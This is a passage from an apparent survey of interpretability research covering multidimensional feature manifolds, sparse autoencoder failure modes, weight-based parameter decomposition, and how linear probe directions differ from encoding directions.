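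The researchers first found this mechanism by looking at separate latents rather than geometry. Ten latents in a dictionary of ten million were active over overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. About two were active at a time, and their relative strengths gave a position between them. Activations rebuilt from the ten latents closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

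Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, so the interference between neighbouring latents is the same thing as the rippling of the curve. They say that splitting a curve into latents imposes a "complexity tax", because one rotation becomes a long list of interactions between latents. The geometric description avoids this, but it takes much more of a researcher's time and is hard to apply to concepts without a known scale.

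A curve can also be present without mattering to the task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. Its activations for numbers lay on a curve, but swapping the readings along one direction per number was enough to change which number it chose. The model adds the two readings in a shared plane, where neurons compare them over limited ranges and later neurons combine the results. The experiment does not show that the model needs these directions, and a straight line is well suited to comparing sizes.

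### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE has no way to represent a curve as one object, because each of its latents is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out what happens when the activations contain curves anyway. They replace the sum of directions with a sum of points on manifolds:

h = m₁ + m₂ + …,

where each mᵢ is a point on the manifold for one active concept, and only a few concepts are active at once. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the usual sum of feature directions. A text about a cold Wednesday would instead contribute one point from a temperature curve and one from the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and do not claim that networks follow it exactly.

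An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

| Pattern | Which latents represent the manifold | How their activity is related |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | One small group whose directions span the whole manifold | They tend to be active together |
| Tiling, in its pure form | Many latents, each for its own region | They tend to exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many partly redundant latents, some specific and some broad | Some pairs are active together and others exclude one another |

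The weekday circle shows why training might favour tiling. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. If one of them points at Monday, Monday needs one active latent and each other day needs two, an average of 1.86 per day. The strengths of the active latents add up to 1.64 on average. With one latent for each day, both averages fall to 1. An SAE with enough spare latents can therefore lower its sparsity penalty by dividing the circle into days.

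Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. For each manifold, including those for weekdays, years, colours and temperatures, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed the manifold.

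Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving until there were far more latents than dimensions, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds. Many latents responded to a limited region, but their ranges overlapped and some mixed several patterns, which is called dilution. When the concept was the year, most designs had some latents for a particular last digit and others for the decade.

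Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, since a large set of local pieces can rebuild a curve accurately. Comparing the latents' directions doesn't reliably find the pieces either, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents are active together or exclude one another. It recovered the known manifolds for temperature and colour, and found one that nobody had labelled, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

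### Feature splitting and brittle steering

Tiling could explain *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. If the underlying concept is a continuous curve, a larger dictionary can always divide it more finely, and there is no correct number of pieces. Tiling would also explain some of the variation in dictionaries between training runs, because a circle has no natural place to put the boundaries. But splitting can also reflect real subtypes, such as dog breeds, so a split latent alone is not evidence of a manifold. Pieces that follow one another in order as the concept's value changes would be evidence of one.

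Single latents would also work poorly for steering the model. Suppose an activation represents Monday at strength 1 and a researcher adds the Wednesday direction at strength 1. The result points in the direction of Tuesday, with a length of 1.25. To get closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday, the researcher has to add more than 2.25 units of Wednesday, which makes this part of the activation more than twice its normal length. Such an activation would rarely if ever have occurred in training. Removing Monday before adding Wednesday avoids the problem, but the researcher has to know which day the activation already represents.

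In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a curve to the average activations for each answer and moved the model's activation along it in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

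Distances along the curve also predicted how much the model's answers differed, and did so better than straight-line distances. The correlations were 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages. However, these measurements come from layer 28 of 32, which is so near the output that activations could be expected to resemble the final answer. They are better evidence about how to steer a late layer than about how the model reasons in earlier ones.

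### Featurizers that look for subspaces

One can also train a tool whose basic unit is a subspace, instead of regrouping latents afterwards. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced *block-sparse featurizers*, which divide the dictionary into blocks of, say, three directions. For each activation, the two main versions keep the few blocks with the greatest overall strength and set the rest to zero. The coordinates within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The strength of a block shows whether its concept is present, and the position within the block shows which value the concept has. For weekdays, a two-dimensional block would have the same strength for each day, and its coordinates would trace the circle.

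The coordinates in a block have to switch on together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that control robots, explains that the block would otherwise break up into ordinary one-dimensional features.

On artificial data made by adding up known manifolds, a single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each manifold's variance, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 per cent. The main results on real networks come from vision models. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the most compact description of the activations. One reason is that specifying which blocks are active takes less information than specifying which latents are. Choosing three latents out of 30 takes about 12 bits, because there are 4,060 possible combinations, while choosing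 one block out of ten takes about 3.3 bits. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used about three.

They conclude that most concepts in such models are multidimensional. The measurement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a block that uses three dimensions might contain one irreducible three-dimensional feature or three unrelated one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that a single block sometimes captured up to three separate one-dimensional features in artificial data. Applying the irreducibility tests of Engels and colleagues to each block would help distinguish the two cases.

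The figure of three dimensions may not apply to language. In their blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun note that the result is perhaps unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. They also doubt that block sparsity is the right assumption for every kind of model.

Features can also split when a featurizer uses blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram built an artificial dataset from 64 straight and 64 curved features, and gave the featurizer the correct number of active blocks and more than enough blocks in total. It still divided some features between two blocks, which usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape, whereas SAE latents tend to cover different stretches of it. Which features split varied between training runs, and changing the number of blocks did not help.

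A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found most features spread over several blocks in the real vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, though they report on these only briefly. Subspaces suit these shapes better than single directions do, but a block, like a latent, is not guaranteed to match a feature of the model.

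### Why a circle can still be linear

Multidimensional features don't necessarily contradict the linear representation hypothesis as Olah defines it. His version requires features to add together and to keep their meaning when scaled, but not to be one-dimensional. In his 2024 note for Anthropic, he argues that most interpretability methods depend on these two properties and could adapt to multidimensional features. If the properties failed, researchers would have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret a model's weights.

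The two requirements restrict the shapes a feature can have. Addition works if the feature's subspace is nearly perpendicular to those of other features. Scaling works only if moving towards or away from the origin changes just the strength of "Wednesday", so that reaching "Thursday" requires a change of angle. When all intensities are included, a circle becomes a cone or a filled disc.

The weekday results fit this description quite well. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the weekday group varied most in intensity, so they suggest picturing the whole shape as a cone. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle within the plane. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in Olah's sense, but reject the idea that each one needs only a single dimension.

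Olah also warns against discarding the smaller dimensions of a manifold as noise. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have nearly parallel directions, so they are hard to distinguish with a linear read-out. A model may bend the curve into extra dimensions to separate them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku later turned out to do with character counts.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric test of linearity. The *tangent space* at an activation consists of the directions in which the activation can move slightly and still be one that the model produces. Suppose an activation is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are feature directions. Either amount can change a little, so c₁ and c₂ both belong to the tangent space, and so does the activation itself. On a circle centred at the origin, an activation at (1, 0) can move only up or down, so its projection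 onto the tangent space is zero. Splitting each activation into its tangent part and the remainder should therefore separate straight features from curved ones.

It did so almost perfectly in a small network that the researchers had trained to add numbers modulo 53, which it did with circles, and to copy a list of independent values. When they kept only the tangent part, the network still copied well, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved the addition but made the copying much worse.

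Mackey and colleagues then applied the method to three language models, using a tool that estimates which words an activation makes more likely later in the text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part alone gave clearer readings than the whole activation on five of six sets of tests and equally clear readings on the sixth, which involved poetry. OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results on several sets, but not on arithmetic. On the arithmetic tests, the remainder alone gave better readings than the whole activation in OLMo, while in Llama each part alone did worse than the whole.

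The paper concludes that linear components carry most of the interpretable content, but that content may still be multidimensional. If a circular feature can vary in intensity, an activation at (1, 0) can move outwards as well as around the circle. The vector (1, 0) then lies in its own tangent space, so the test counts it as linear. The result therefore supports linearity in Olah's sense and is compatible with a model full of multidimensional features whose intensities vary.

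### One large feature or a family of small ones

Olah describes a linear manifold as equivalent to an infinite family of one-dimensional features, one for each ray. Accurate reconstruction is not evidence for one description over the other, as the ten latents for character count show. A useful test has to measure something that would differ if the model treated certain points on the curve as special.

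Olah suggested looking between the points. Engels and colleagues did this with phrases such as "very late on Monday", and in layer 30 of Mistral the activations moved from Monday towards Tuesday, as expected if the feature is continuous. But separate features for Monday and Tuesday, both partly active, would also put the activation between them. The vector for an equal mixture of two neighbouring days is 90 per cent as long as one on the circle, and ordinary variation in intensity could hide that difference.

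Mixing days that are far apart is more informative. The midpoint of a straight line between Monday and Thursday on the weekday circle points between Tuesday and Wednesday, at 22 per cent of the circle's radius. If later layers used only the angle in this plane, the model should favour Tuesday or Wednesday at that point. If each day had a separate feature, Monday and Thursday would be equally active. Wurgaft and colleagues saw jumps along straight paths, which look more like separate features, or like a curve that bends through enough extra dimensions to keep the days apart. In Mistral's layer 5, by contrast, the angle determined the answer even inside the circle, although the researchers had averaged away everything outside the plane. Both descriptions may be right at different depths, with days becoming more separate as the model gets closer to choosing a word.

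Another approach is to examine what later layers do. An attention head that rotates the whole character-count curve treats every count the same way, which is a good reason to call the curve one feature. Qwen, however, needs only a line through its curve to compare two numbers. In the vision model InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers curved edges at every orientation, and they attribute the many separate SAE latents for these edges to the SAE itself. But the network's neurons also divide up the orientations, and each applies its own non-linear function, so some of the division comes from the network's architecture.

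The perturbation test of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could be adapted to determine whether a particular layer represents weekdays as separate features or as one continuous feature. If they are separate, pushing an activation towards a blend of Tuesday and Wednesday should require a larger perturbation than pushing it towards either day. If there is one continuous feature, the required size should vary smoothly around the circle, without a dip at each day. Their published experiment cannot answer this because neighbouring days overlap far too much to have passed its limit on cosine similarity.

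## Whether a model has one correct list of features

Researchers may have to describe the weekday plane as one feature at one layer and as seven at another. This raises the question of whether a model has a definite list of features that better tools would eventually find. Much of the case for cataloguing features depends on the assumption that it does.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Critics call the full version of this assumption the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that every activation is a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength; that every feature is one-dimensional, so a single number gives its value; and that the features explain the model's computation, because each layer reads some of them and writes others. Much SAE research also assumes that people can understand each feature on its own. If all this were true, a complete catalogue of features would completely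 describe the model, and a safety researcher could check the model by searching the catalogue for dangerous features.

The premises can fail separately. The weekday circle is a problem for the claim that features are one-dimensional, but researchers could repair that claim by allowing features with more than one dimension. The claim about computation is harder to repair. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search through thousands of positions gave it a higher score. The program stores the score, but the reason for the preference is the whole search, which no single variable holds. Similarly, a model could reliably pursue a goal through many separate mechanisms without having a "goal" feature. A catalogue of features would miss behaviour produced this way, and nobody knows how much of a language model's behaviour that is.

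A catalogue can also list a feature without explaining what it depends on, which is the main work. An "Arabic" feature might depend only on which letters appear or also on grammar, and the label is the same in both cases.

### Elephants and attributes

The sum premise can fail even if every feature is one-dimensional and easy to read. Interpretability researchers have debated a hypothetical model that places 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The subspace has perpendicular axes for attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail, so the direction for "elephant" is a combination of attributes:

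e = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₅₀a₅₀.

Here a₁ to a₅₀ are the attribute directions, and c₁ to c₅₀ are the amounts of each attribute that elephants have. Because e has length 1, the squares of these amounts add up to 1, and a typical amount is 1/√50, or about 0.14.

Some circuits in the model read along e to look up facts about elephants. Others read along the direction for size, which the model also uses for houses and economies. Both kinds of reading are linear. An elephant changes the readings for other animals by about 0.14, which is small enough that a threshold of 0.5 nearly always picks out the right animal if the animals' directions are otherwise random. If the text mentions two animals, the interference rises to about 0.2, and about five of the other 998 animals wrongly pass the threshold. The scheme therefore works only when few animals are present at once.

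This model uses 1,050 variables, but they cannot all be entries in one dictionary. The elephant entry at strength 1 rebuilds e, and so do the 50 attribute entries together, at strengths c₁ to c₅₀. Their sum is therefore 2e, twice the actual activation. Halving all the strengths corrects the total but makes each strength wrong. A circuit that reads only "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from the elephant entry and half from the 50 attributes.

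Dropping one of the two lists doesn't help much. If the dictionary contains only attributes, every fact about elephants needs 50 connections. If it contains only animals, a circuit that uses size has a small connection to each of 1,000 animals. In either case, a researcher would find many connections where the model does something simple.

The main objection is that this model has no separate representation of an elephant, only of attributes such as large and grey. If every attribute changed, nothing would identify the animal as an elephant, and a rabbit with the same 50 attributes would produce the same activation. On this view, the attributes are the real features, and a good dictionary should list only those.

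Defenders of the example reply that e is special because circuits read it, whatever it is made of. Every direction in a layer of neurons is a combination of neurons, yet few people conclude that only the neurons are real. Defenders also point out that the example can be changed to give each animal its own identity, by adding 50 dimensions in which the animals have random directions. But a circuit that detects elephants would still depend on all the attributes, because it does best to read both the original 50 dimensions and the new ones. Using 100 dimensions instead of 50 reduces the interference from about 0.14 to 0.10.

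The reply is convincing if a feature is a variable that the model represents and uses, because the entries on both lists then count as features. The objection is about which list describes the activations more compactly, and later layers need not use the more compact one. We do not know whether language models resemble the example. The overlapping scales of meaning in Llama and Qwen would fit it, but they would also fit a model that has a feature for goodness and never uses "kind" as a single variable.

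### Absorption, dictionary size and random seeds

Tests on actual SAEs have found more practical problems. The gaps that Chanin and colleagues found in seemingly clear latents, known as *feature absorption*, result from how SAEs are trained. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short", each with strength 1. An accurate dictionary needs two active latents for "short", and their strengths total 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both the number of active latents and their total strength fall, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "starts with S" latent is then active on most words that start with S but not on "short", and its strongest activations would not reveal the gap.

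If a model had one correct list of features and SAEs found it, a larger SAE would only add features that a smaller one had missed, and retraining would produce the same dictionary. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers that found otherwise. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

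In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. To test the effect of size, they compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents per layer. They counted two latents as counterparts if their output directions had a cosine above 0.5. By this measure, 57 per cent of the latents in the smaller transcoder had more than one counterpart in the larger one. The larger transcoder had apparently split many of the smaller one's latents instead of only adding new ones.

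When transcoders were retrained from different random starting weights, the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest match in the second run was 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, but only 0.44 for those trained to preserve the model's final output.

An average of 0.81 is far from perfect agreement but also far above chance, since the closest of several thousand random directions in this model would have a cosine of about 0.15. The average doesn't show whether most latents recur almost exactly while a minority have no counterpart, or whether nearly all come out slightly different. That difference matters to a researcher who relies on one particular latent.

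Goodfire, the interpretability company behind this work, argues that larger SAEs describe a model's behaviour at different resolutions rather than approaching a single best explanation. In the extreme case, a large enough dictionary could have one latent for every piece of training text, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

### Partly random autoencoders

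Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality can distinguish a correct dictionary from an incorrect one. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 features active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones.

When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found only 7 to 9 per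 cent, almost all of them the most common.

The test is hard because, by the earlier estimate for typical inputs, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference of about √(20/100), or 0.45, nearly half the reading of an active feature. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be recovered from the data, and the explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had missed them.

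Real activations come with no known list of correct features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately weakened ones. An SAE has an *encoder*, which sets how active each latent is, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. One weakened version kept its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and another kept its random encoder directions fixed. A milder "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

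They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAE on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a language model at predicting activity from a latent's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
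| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because the encoder could learn freely and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did much worse on some measures. They explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance, and with a random decoder the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

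On the probing test, however, an SAE with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE, when both used 225 active latents. An SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found a feature of the model. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

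### Missing the list and having no list

These experiments could mean that SAEs miss the model's features, or that the model has no unique set of features to find. Most of the evidence supports only the first conclusion. Absorption can only occur if the model has a "starts with S" feature for the SAE to miss. The artificial data had a single correct list by construction, and most SAEs still failed to find it, so disagreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that no correct list exists.

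Agreement between training runs would not prove that a model has one correct list of features either. Two runs with the same sparsity penalty could produce the same error, for example by absorbing the "starts with S" feature into the latent for "short" both times. The latents of the transcoders trained layer by layer matched best between runs, but they still split when the dictionary grew.

To show that no unique list exists, researchers would need several lists that explain the model's computation equally well. A circle in the residual stream could be a simple example. If every later layer treated all the angles on it alike, any two perpendicular axes in its plane would work equally well, so no pair would be the correct one. The plane would still be a definite feature. This kind of non-uniqueness is limited, and a method that looks for subspaces could handle it.

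The model in the animals example does have a definite list of 1,050 variables, but no dictionary of its activations assigns them the right strengths. Even a perfect SAE would fail to recover the list, because its latents have to add up to the activation.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some researchers conclude that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find patterns that help describe the activations, rather than features the model uses.

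Activations can inherit structure from the data even if the model doesn't use that structure. Suppose a network's inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes the two numbers separately. An SAE could use many latents to represent the curve, even though it plays no part in the network's computation. Qwen's curve for numbers may be partly like this.

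Sparsity can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong units. If a picture contains one coloured shape, a dictionary of combinations needs one active latent ("red square"), while a dictionary of separate properties needs two ("red" and "square"). If the picture contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing, the combinations need nine active latents and the separate properties need six. An SAE would tend to learn combinations in the first case and separate properties in the second, regardless of which ones later layers use.

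Finally, a calculation can leave by-products that the next layer doesn't use. Suppose ten neurons jointly approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum defines the only direction that matters, but a researcher couldn't identify it from the ten activations alone and would have to look at the next layer's weights.

Other researchers accept these examples but draw a weaker conclusion. They argue that steering can reveal whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, and that a different breakdown of the same information is still informative, just as it would be informative to learn that a model distinguishes red squares from blue circles even if it stores colour and shape separately.

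Steering can help identify structure that the model ignores, but it is less useful for choosing between similar directions, because adding a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to the true feature still changes that feature's reading by 80 per cent as much as adding the feature itself would. Critics reply that the defence of different breakdowns would also apply to individual neurons, which describe a layer's activations without error. People can understand many SAE latents and few neurons. This is a good reason to use SAEs, but it depends as much on the people reading them as on the model.

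### Decomposing the weights

If activations do not determine which features a model uses, an obvious alternative is to study the weights that use them. A weight matrix W turns an incoming vector x into Wx. *Parameter decomposition* writes the matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component takes the dot product of v with the incoming vector and adds u, scaled by the result, to the output. In the animals example, v could be the "elephant" direction for one component and the "size" direction for another. The components have to add up to the weights, but their v directions don't have to add up to the activation, so both lists can appear without counting anything twice.

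The earliest method of this kind needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which introduced a method that needs less computation. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model, using a version they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

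In VPD, a separate network estimates each component's importance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. Training keeps the number of important components low. It also requires the model's output to stay almost the same when any combination of the unimportant components is fully or partly removed. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the combinations that change the output most.

Testing every combination discourages invented components. Suppose a single weight of 1 does the same job for two words. A decomposition could replace it with one component of 1 for each word and a correction of −1, which still add up to 1. With only the first word's component on, the output for that word is correct. But if the second word's component is also on and the correction is off, the output is 2, so this decomposition fails the test, whereas one that keeps the original weight passes.

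Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices in their model's attention modules and multilayer perceptrons. About 10,000 components were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many had a clear role, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be", but others were extremely broad. Two components that together direct attention to recent tokens mattered on 97 and nearly 100 per cent of tokens, and both were spread over several attention heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

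The number of components in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. (The total is lower here because they counted components differently.) By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

A second comparison is less convincing. Only 2.7 per cent of the components in the smallest decomposition had more than one counterpart in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for transcoder latents. But VPD components are hard to match even between two runs that differ only in their random seed, where the average best cosine was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.52 for the reading directions. With a threshold of 0.5, many components may have had no counterpart, which would keep the figure low even if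 splitting occurred.

These cosines are well above the 0.13 that Bushnaq and colleagues measured before training but well below the 0.81 for ordinary transcoders, so weight decomposition has not produced a single stable list so far. The researchers doubt that one exists. Neural networks may learn well partly because so many settings of their weights work, and there could likewise be a range of equally faithful decompositions. The researchers consider consistency between runs desirable but less important than describing the computation correctly.

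Their decomposition is also only approximately faithful. Keeping only the components with any estimated importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When they searched harder for damaging combinations than they had while training the decomposition, they found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal ruined the output. They think the decomposition could be made much more robust, but they don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can add up many small, accidental effects that would rarely matter in practice.

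A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that computation in transformers is sparse enough for this approach. Another participant in the discussion thought that VPD should in theory be able to separate two circuits that are often active together, but did not know whether it could in practice. This question is important for larger models because Gemma has many dense latents.

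### From small models to larger ones

In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai) reported a method that works on larger models by using activations again. It trains a sparse code to reconstruct the activations, as an SAE does, and uses the same code to switch weight components on and off, so each component is tied to one latent. Training also compares the components' combined output with the weight matrix's output, instead of relying on the model's final predictions.

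Cao and colleagues tested the method, called ASPD, on one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
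| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

In Qwen, removing the ASPD components with the strongest effect on a chosen activation feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random components. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, so its components were no better than random ones. These results suggest that VPD's success on a small model does not carry over easily to a large one. They do not show how well VPD would work on all the matrices of a large model at once, which is closer to how Bushnaq and colleagues used it.

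ASPD uses activations to choose among the many possible decompositions of a weight matrix, because Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine which one is right. But the sparse code used to choose resembles an SAE's, and it could split or absorb features for the same reasons. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. That requirement discourages invented components. For now, VPD protects better against feature splitting, while ASPD produces more interpretable components in models of a useful size.

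Activations may also be needed to judge whether a classifier is safe. Its weights can show how it separates two groups of inputs, but its safety depends on what those groups are, and researchers can learn that only by looking at inputs.

### Uses for an imperfect dictionary

A dictionary of features can be useful even if it isn't the correct one. The latent for errors in code helped reveal how Claude 3 Sonnet handles faulty programs, and it would have done so even if the model's own variable were broader or pointed in a slightly different direction. If a partly random SAE can classify text about as well as an ordinary one, then success at such tasks doesn't require the right features, and researchers who need only a working classifier don't have to wait for them.

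One good latent and an experiment that confirms its effect may be enough to show that a model represents something worrying. The imperfections matter more when researchers want to show that a model represents nothing worrying, because that would require a dictionary that leaves out nothing important. In the artificial data with realistic frequencies, most SAEs missed more than 90 per cent of the features, and rare features were the most likely to be missing.

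## What a probe's direction means

Researchers can study one concept, such as deception, by labeling some examples, training a linear probe on the activations and examining the direction it finds. They do not need a complete dictionary of features. The direction might match a variable of the model, but it could also be a mixture of several variables or a line through a larger shape. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the training method arrives at a direction.

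### Two directions from the same examples

Suppose a researcher has positive examples, in which the concept is present, and negative examples, in which it is absent. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the two classes. The simplest direction to compute is the *difference of class means*,

δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

It describes how activations move, on average, when the label changes from negative to positive.

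Classifying individual examples is a different problem, because activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. For any weights w, the average readings of the two classes differ by w · δ, and the readings within each class have a variance of wᵀΣw. Here Σ is the *within-class covariance*, a table of how the entries of the activation vary together among examples with the same label. The best weights make the gap large compared with the scatter, so they maximise

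(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

If the scatter is equal in all directions, the best w points along δ. If it is not, one can rescale the space until it is, point the weights along the difference of means there, and convert them back. The result is the *linear discriminant*,

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Multiplying δ by the inverse of Σ lowers the weight on directions with a lot of irrelevant variation. Where two entries share the same noise, it weights them so that the noise cancels. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than a linear one with direction Σ⁻¹δ. In that case, logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, approaches the same direction as the number of examples grows. A strong penalty on large weights moves it back towards δ.

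The discriminant w is therefore a *read-out direction*, which predicts the concept. The difference of means δ estimates the *encoding direction*, along which activations move when the concept changes. Since Σw = δ, a researcher who knows Σ can calculate either direction from the other. The two point the same way only if variation along δ is uncorrelated with variation in every perpendicular direction.

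### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = c, so it is always correct. But switching the concept on changes only x₁, so the encoding direction is (1, 0). Anyone who took the probe's weights as a description of the representation would wrongly conclude that x₂ encodes the concept with a negative sign, when x₂ contains only noise.

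Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used this example to warn brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their version, x₁ might record a brain signal plus the heartbeat and x₂ only the heartbeat. A surgeon who used the classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, the class averages differ by 3 in x₁ and not at all in x₂, yet the best weights are (1, 2). By their figures, x₁ alone would classify about 93 per cent of cases correctly, and adding x₂ raises this to about 99 per cent.

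The probe's direction and the encoding direction can be almost perpendicular. If x₂ contains the same noise at a tenth of the strength, the weights have to be (1, −10), and their cosine with the encoding direction falls from 0.71 to 0.10. Interference between features has the same effect as noise, which is why the earlier probe for "cat" needed a negative weight to remove the contribution of "happy".

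In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct, then trained linear probes to predict the label. They trained 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers of two models.

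The median cosine between a probe's weights and its encoding direction was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so more than 90 per cent of a typical weight vector's squared length lay outside the encoding direction. The encoding direction calculated from the weights agreed almost perfectly with the difference of means (0.99), as the algebra predicts. The difference of means was also more stable than the weights. When each probe was trained five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means.

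*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the words that best match a probe's weights formed no meaningful pattern at any layer. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes do not work through directions people can easily interpret. But weights that mostly cancel noise would give the same result even if the encoding direction matched sensible words. Projecting the difference of means onto the vocabulary would be a fairer test.

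### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means has a weakness of its own, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. Let f be the direction of the concept and g the direction of a second concept, which is present in 90 per cent of the positive examples and 30 per cent of the negative ones. For instance, most of the deceptive texts in a dataset might be about money. Then

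δ = f + (0.9 − 0.3)g = f + 0.6g.

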